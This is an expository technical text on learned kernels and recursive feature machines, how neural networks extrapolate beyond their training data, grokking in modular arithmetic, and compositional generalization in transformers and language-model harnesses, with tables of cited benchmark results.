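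If all the weights start at zero, a Gaussian kernel detects only linear effects. The initial signal for a coordinate x depends on the average of yy′(x − x′)² over pairs of independent examples with labels y and y′. If the labels average zero, this equals −2 times the square of the average of xy. When x is a standard normal variable and the label is x² − 1, the signal is therefore zero, even though x determines the label. A Laplacian kernel built on the sum of absolute differences replaces (x − x′)² with |x − x′|, and the average is then nonzero whenever x alone helps to predict the label.

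If the label is x₁x₂ and the coordinates are independent with mean zero, neither kernel can detect x₁ or x₂ when all weights start at zero, because neither coordinate predicts the label alone. Once x₂ has a nonzero weight, the signal for x₁ appears. An RFM avoids this problem by starting with equal positive weights on all coordinates, though with limited data the signal can still be too weak to use.

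### Predictions from tables of data

Learned kernels suit tabular data because tables often have many columns, only some of which matter. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran RFMs on 121 classification datasets that researchers had already used to compare 179 methods.

Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, used the same collection to test a different way of learning a kernel. They start from a network but never train its predictions. Instead, they adjust its parameters so that ridge regression with its tangent kernel should have a low test error. The test error is unknown, so they minimise an estimate of it, the kernel alignment risk estimator (KARE):

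KARE = (1/n) yᵀ(G/n + zI)⁻²y / [(1/n) tr((G/n + zI)⁻¹)]²

G is the kernel table and y the labels, as before, z is the ridge penalty, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The formula divides the average squared training error by the square of the average share of a label that the regression leaves unfitted. If the kernel can fit 80% of any random labels, that share is 0.2, so the formula multiplies the training error by 25. This penalises kernels that fit well only because they can fit anything.

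The table shows each method's average accuracy over the 121 datasets and the share of datasets on which it reached at least 95% of the best method's accuracy.

| Method | Average accuracy | Within 95% of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel trained with KARE | 85.45% | 85.12% |
| RFM | 85.37% | 85.96% |
| Tangent kernel of a trained network | 85.13% | 80.16% |
| Laplacian kernel, fixed | 83.76% | 74.38% |
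| Tangent kernel, fixed | 82.70% | 68.60% |
| Random forest | 81.96% | 68.60% |
| Neural network | 79.37% | 53.72% |

All three learned kernels beat the fixed ones, but by less than three percentage points on average. The differences among the three are too small to rank them. For their two kernels, Schwab and colleagues report the highest test accuracy over all the settings they tried, which can inflate the results. The neural network's score comes from Radhakrishnan and colleagues' comparison, so the gap between it and the trained network's kernel doesn't show that a kernel beats the network it came from. Schwab and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 examples and ten input coordinates are better evidence for that. The kernel trained with KARE had the lowest error, followed by the trained network's kernel and then the network.

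The main obstacle is that solving for the regression weights takes much more computation as the number of examples grows. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting the data. It fits an RFM to a sample, takes the leading eigenvector of its AGOP, and divides the examples at the median along that direction. It repeats this until each group has at most about 60,000 examples, then trains a separate RFM on each group.

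Splitting also allows each group to have its own kernel. In one artificial example, the label depends on three coordinates if x₀ is positive and on three others if it is not. A single RFM would mark all seven coordinates as relevant. Beaglehole and colleagues' method first splits on x₀, then finds the right three coordinates on each side.

It had the lowest average error on 100 regression datasets and ranked third on 200 classification datasets, compared with 31 other methods that included neural networks, boosted decision trees and a pretrained transformer for tables. It was also significantly better than a fixed kernel and the original RFM. Some of that gain comes from changes other than kernel learning, such as a wider choice of starting kernels and the option of using only the diagonal of the AGOP, which suits tables because each column has its own meaning.

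### Concept directions in language models

The same algorithm can detect concepts inside a language model. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations at each layer on prompts with and without a given concept, then trained an RFM at each layer to tell the two groups apart. The leading eigenvectors of each RFM's AGOP are the directions that matter most for detecting the concept. A final predictor combines the activations along these directions from all the layers.

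The table shows accuracy at detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) from the activations of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. For HaluEval-Wild, the task is instead to sort questions likely to cause hallucinations into six types.

| Detector | HaluEval | HaluEval, general questions | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, RFM | 93.8% | 83.7% | 68.4% | 64.5% |
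| All layers, linear regression | 92.9% | 84.0% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
| Best single layer, RFM | 91.6% | 82.0% | 63.9% | 70.2% |
| Best single layer, linear regression | 92.0% | 78.6% | 62.6% | 68.6% |

The gains over linear regression are mostly small. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild they are smaller than the variation between random splits, which is about three to nine percentage points. The clearest gain is 3.4 points on general questions with a single layer, and it disappears when the detectors combine all layers. The theory would predict small gains if a concept corresponds roughly to one direction and the label rises steadily along it, because linear regression can then find that direction without a learned kernel.

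Adding a multiple of the leading eigenvector to the activations at every layer can also steer a model's output towards the concept. Beaglehole and colleagues used this to make models answer in Shakespearean English or in a different programming language. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) includes the leading eigenvector of an RFM's AGOP among its options for the steering direction. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) includes RFMs among five ways to extract such a direction. The simplest of the five subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

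## Can networks and learned kernels predict far from their training data?

Ordinary test images lie outside the convex hull of the training images but are still of the same kind. A drawing differs more from the training data if the training images were all photographs, as does a text 64 times as long as any in training. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation as prediction on inputs outside the support of the training distribution, the region where training inputs can occur. By this definition, predicting the label of a new CIFAR photograph is not extrapolation.

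Nobody knows the exact support of a real dataset, so researchers need another measure of unfamiliarity. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier to tell new inputs from training inputs, then scored the new inputs by the average probability it gave that they were new. The score is 0.5 if the classifier can't tell the two apart and 1 if it always can. They acknowledge that the score can mislead. For example, a test set of only red cars is easy to tell from a varied training set, but a network trained on the varied set should handle red cars well.

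### ReLU networks become linear

Xu and colleagues proved that the output of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network trained in the fixed-kernel regime approaches a straight line along every ray from the origin. At distance t from the origin, the slope along the ray differs from its limit by at most about 1/t.

The small tangent kernel from Sutherland's example, K(x, z) = ⟨x, z⟩ (π − angle between x and z) / 2π, shows why. Moving x ten times as far from the origin in the same direction multiplies ⟨x, z⟩ by ten and leaves the angle unchanged, so every kernel value, and therefore the prediction, grows tenfold. The network in that example predicted 0.33 for an input of length 1, so it predicts 3.3 for an input of length 10 in the same direction. Biases act like an extra input coordinate that always equals 1. Far from the origin, this coordinate hardly affects the angles, so the prediction is still approximately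 linear, though not exactly.

A ReLU network computes a function with finitely many linear pieces, so the function eventually becomes linear along any ray from the origin. Xu and colleagues found that this happens almost immediately outside the training range, in networks of various depths and widths. These networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They could extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, which is linear along each such ray, but only with suitable training settings.

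Even a linear target needs the right training data. Suppose the rule is 2x and the training inputs are 1 and −1. With the kernel above, the trained network predicts 2x everywhere. Without the example at −1, it predicts 20 at x = 10 but 0 at x = −10, because the neurons that are active for positive inputs are inactive for negative ones. In more dimensions, an identity does the same work:

K(x, z) − K(x, −z) = ½⟨x, z⟩

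Opposite training inputs with opposite labels combine into a linear function. Xu and colleagues proved that 2d well-chosen examples of this kind are enough to learn a linear function in d dimensions. Random examples also work as the amount of data grows without limit, if they cover every direction from the origin. The networks extrapolated badly when one coordinate was constant in training or when some coordinates were always negative. Training images that show camels only in deserts have a similar gap, because none shows a camel on grass.

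Networks with other activation functions fail on different targets. Tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target well, but only if the training range was wide enough, and they did not extrapolate other functions. Networks with squared activations could extrapolate a quadratic with two layers but not with four, because each extra layer raises the degree of the polynomial the network computes.

### Building part of the rule into the network

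Some networks handle nonlinear tasks far from their training data. Graph networks, for example, have found shortest paths in graphs much larger than those they were trained on. A graph network stores a vector for each node and updates it in rounds. In each round, a small ReLU network processes the information from each neighbour, and the graph network combines the results.

The Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths also works in rounds. To update a node, it adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the link between them and takes the smallest sum. If the graph network combines results by taking their minimum, its small ReLU networks only have to learn the addition, which is linear. If it adds the results instead, the small networks have to learn the minimum themselves, and they can't extend a nonlinear function beyond the training data.

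Xu and colleagues tested graph neural networks on graphs with sizes, structures and link lengths not seen in training. Networks that took the minimum over each node's neighbors extrapolated well, and networks that summed over them did not. The choice mattered much less on graphs like those in training, so ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

Changing the inputs can have the same effect. To predict how bodies move under gravity, a network normally has to learn how the pull depends on mass and distance. Xu and colleagues calculated this dependence in advance and supplied the result as an input. This added no new information but made the network's remaining task linear, and its predictions improved for masses and distances that were not in its training data. The drawback is that someone has to know this part of the rule already, or search through many designs to find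 it.

### Bounded predictions and the best constant guess

Linear growth can be dangerous if, say, an unusually bright camera image makes a controller send an extreme voltage to a robot arm. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer normalisation prevents it in very wide networks. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales a layer's values so that their mean and variance are fixed. The tangent kernel of any input with itself then never exceeds some constant C, and a kernel value between two inputs can't exceed C either. The ridgeless prediction k(x)ᵀG⁻¹y is therefore never larger in size than

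n · C · max|yᵢ| / λ_min

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of G. (The paper's own bound grows only with the square root of the labels. This can't be right, because multiplying every label by four multiplies the prediction by four.)

In experiments with one input coordinate, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off. One target was a straight line, for which continuing the trend is correct. Layer normalisation therefore limits the size of errors but doesn't make predictions correct.

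Across eight image and text datasets, Kang and colleagues found instead that deep networks' predictions moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. The constant was usually close to the best prediction that ignores the input. For a squared-error loss this is the average training label, and for a classifier it is the share of each class in the training data.

Kang and colleagues explain the drift toward a constant output as follows. A trained layer responds mainly to a few directions, and unfamiliar inputs produce activities that are less aligned with them. The signal therefore shrinks from layer to layer until the biases, which don't depend on the input, determine most of the output. When the researchers set the activities in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant guess rather than zero. Networks that predict both a value and its uncertainty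 gave larger uncertainties for unfamiliar inputs.

This is compatible with linear growth along rays. Doubling all the pixel values of an image moves it along a ray, and the output of a ReLU network without biases doubles too. Rotating an image mostly changes the direction of its pixel vector, which can become less aligned with the weights.

The drift has known exceptions. It did not occur for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network. In a network that estimates age from faces, blurring the images moved predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled noise raised the predicted ages, moving them away from it. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

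A designer can also use the drift to make a system cautious. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier gets a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A blind guess gets 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the best constant choice. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict these rewards, and the networks abstained more often as the images became noisier. Standard classifiers almost never abstained, since abstaining is never the correct label in their training data.

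The table compares these patterns with the kernel methods from the example with three points on a line.

| Predictor | Far from the training data | When this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel ridge regression | Returns to zero | The labels fade to zero |
| Gaussian Nadaraya-Watson | Gives the label of the nearest training input | The labels level off |
| Very wide ReLU network | Follows a straight line along each ray | The target is linear along rays |
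| Very wide ReLU network with layer normalisation | Stays within a fixed range | The target levels off in the same way |
| Deep image and text networks | Often drift towards the best constant guess | The input says nothing about the label |

If the labels average zero and the loss is squared error, the Gaussian kernel regressor and the drifting network both predict zero far from the training data. Otherwise, the Gaussian regressor still predicts zero there, which has no connection with the labels.

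### Filling in closed shapes

Courtois and colleagues tested whether a network would find a simple, exact rule for filling in closed shapes. The input is a shape's outline, and the output is the filled shape. A program can do this by moving along each row of pixels and counting the outline marks it has crossed. A pixel is inside the shape if the count is odd.

A U-Net, a network that processes images at several scales, was trained to fill in shapes using 10,000 examples. On test shapes from the same generator, its filled areas overlapped with the correct ones by 99.80%. It also filled some tricky shapes perfectly, but on a more complex shape the overlap fell to 51%, which would not happen if the network had learned to count marks.

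They then simplified the task to a single row of 128 positions and designed a network that could represent the rule exactly. It relies on the fact that, for two numbers u and v that are each 0 or 1, a pair of ReLU neurons can compute whether their sum is odd:

max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u)

Applying the operation to pairs of positions, then to pairs of results, and so on takes seven rounds for 128 positions. Courtois and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 rows with ten marks each. When they tested it on 100,000 rows with 20 marks each, the error was about 1 in 10 million.

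The test rows were geometrically far from the training data. The entries of every training row add up to 10, and so do the entries of any weighted average of training rows, even with negative weights. A row with 20 marks is therefore outside the flat space that the training data span, and predicting there is what Ord calls hyperpolation. The network still succeeded because its structure suited the rule.

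Learning the rule depended on the network's starting weights and architecture. The narrowest network that can represent the rule has two channels per layer, but networks with fewer than eight channels learned it only if their starting weights were already close to the solution. Slightly enlarging one of the convolutions prevented the network from learning the rule. When Courtois and colleagues added extra convolutions, the network learned a different solution whose error grew from about 0.0001 with four marks to 0.01 with 20.

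Gradient-based training produced both the successful network and the failures, so Domingos's account has to cover both. A network that compares new inputs with known ones can still learn a rule if the comparison it has learned fits that rule.

### Modular arithmetic without a neural network

Modular arithmetic shows how a learned similarity comes to fit a rule. Addition modulo 61 works like a clock with 61 hours, so 40 + 30 = 9. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) studied this task with recursive feature machines, the kernel method that reweights its inputs by the AGOP. They trained the machines on some of the 3,721 possible pairs of numbers and tested them on the rest.

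The input is a list of 122 zeros and ones, with a single 1 in each half marking one of the two numbers. An unseen pair is always outside the convex hull of the training pairs. Its nearest neighbours are the pairs that share one of its numbers, such as 5 + 8 for 5 + 7, and their sums always differ from its own. A method that copies the labels of nearby examples therefore does worse than guessing.

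As this suggests, the algorithm's accuracy on unseen pairs was near zero in the first rounds, although every round fitted the training pairs exactly. The test error began to fall around the tenth round, and a few rounds later accuracy reached 100%. Neural networks show a similar delay, known as grokking, when they learn this task. As with the star photographs, the recursive feature machine's gain came entirely from the matrix M, which had been changing steadily towards a striped pattern since the first rounds.

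The pattern appears in the block of M that connects the first number with the second. In a circulant block, each entry depends only on the difference between its column and its row, modulo 61. Write c(k) for the entry at difference k. With the quadratic kernel (xᵀMz)², the similarity of the pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′), if they have no number in common, is then

(c(a′ − b) + c(a − b′))²

apart from a constant inside the brackets. The differences a′ − b and a − b′ are equal exactly when a + b = a′ + b′. For 5 + 7 and 3 + 9, both are −4. For 5 + 7 and 3 + 10, they are −4 and −5. If the values c(k) vary randomly around zero with variance 1, pairs with the same sum have an average similarity of 4, and other pairs have an average similarity of 2. The new kernel therefore treats pairs as similar when the rule gives them the same answer.

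Mallinar and colleagues tested whether this pattern is what matters by filling the block with random circulant values, transforming the inputs accordingly and training an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine, which learns no features. It did better than the recursive feature machines that had to learn the pattern. Networks also learned much faster from the transformed inputs. When trained on 17.5% of the pairs, they reached 100% accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while networks trained on the original inputs had not done so after 3,000 passes.

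The method also learned multiplication modulo 61. The matrix it learned looked patternless until Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers as successive powers of 2, which include every nonzero number modulo 61. Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so this ordering turns multiplication into addition, and the stripes reappeared.

Accuracy rises sharply only when the training set contains about a quarter of all pairs, and the test pairs are just new combinations of numbers that appear in training. If neither 7 nor 8 appeared as the first number, swapping their coordinates would leave the training data unchanged, so the algorithm would have to give 7 + 5 and 8 + 5 the same answer.

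### New combinations of familiar steps

A similar question arises for language models when a task combines familiar steps in an unfamiliar way. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to change strings by applying sequences of simple functions, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. Some models learned only from the final outputs, while others also learned from the output of each step.

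Models trained only on final outputs seemed to handle unseen sequences of functions, but mostly when a training sequence computed the same overall function. For example, picking a string's most frequent vowel and then sorting the result gives the same output as picking the vowel alone. When Pruthi and colleagues removed such overlaps between training and test sequences, accuracy fell to near zero. This test is strict because it counts two sequences as equivalent even if their outputs match for only 1% of inputs. Models trained on every step also lost accuracy when functions appeared at test time in positions or pairs that were rare in training. How well the training data covers the possible combinations matters here, much as its coverage of directions matters for ReLU networks.

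Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, explain that writing out its reasoning helps a model because it can apply the same learned step repeatedly, even if it has never seen the whole problem. They proved that the model's error on the whole task is at most a constant times the sum of its errors on the steps. The constant depends on the length of each step, not on the number of steps. As a simple illustration, if each step is wrong at most 0.5% of the time, a chain of 40 steps is wrong at most 20% of the time. The bound requires the steps to resemble those in training and each written state to contain everything the next step needs. In their experiments, only the models trained with written steps handled longer chains than those in training.

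Errors can grow faster when a model has to handle all parts of a task at once. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) tested models on web pages built from familiar components. When the number of components rose from three to eight, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 85% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 97% to 46%. If the models had failed on each component independently, at the rate implied by the three-component results, they would still have succeeded on about 65% and 92% of the eight-component tasks. The paper's method, which learns a simpler environment for the agent, raised the success rates to 61% and 88%, close to these figures. Both models are small or old by current standards, so the drop doesn't measure what the best models can do.

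### Longer inputs and new domains

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, write that current language models can solve superhuman tasks but are still unreliable at solving unseen problems by combining familiar ones. They tested whether a model's harness, the software around it, can reduce this weakness. An ordinary harness puts the whole history of a task into the model's input, which becomes longer and less familiar as the work proceeds. A Recursive Language Model keeps the long text outside the input and writes code that cuts it into short pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the answers.

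Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short versions of six tasks, with and without harnesses, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Without a harness, the model often scored higher on the short training tasks, but not on the long ones. With the recursive harness, scores on the long tasks closely followed the training scores. The comparison disadvantages the plain model most on the longest texts, because they exceeded its normal input length and Zhang and colleagues had to extend that limit artificially.

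The skill also transferred between subjects. The model with the recursive harness improved at detecting spam after training to classify questions by type, and at finding similar mathematics problems after training to find texts with a similar writing style. A harness that let the model write code but not call copies of itself did well on tasks a program could solve, such as following links through a graph, but did poorly when the model had to judge the meaning of many separate passages.

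Zhang and colleagues attribute the success to the prompts being "locally in-distribution", meaning each call to the model gets a familiar kind of input even if the whole task is new. They loosely define familiar inputs as prompts the model can answer reliably, so part of the explanation is true by definition. Their measurements give the explanation some independent support. The code the model wrote for long tasks closely resembled its code for short ones, and on a task with known answers for each piece, accuracy on the pieces was about as high in the long version as in training.
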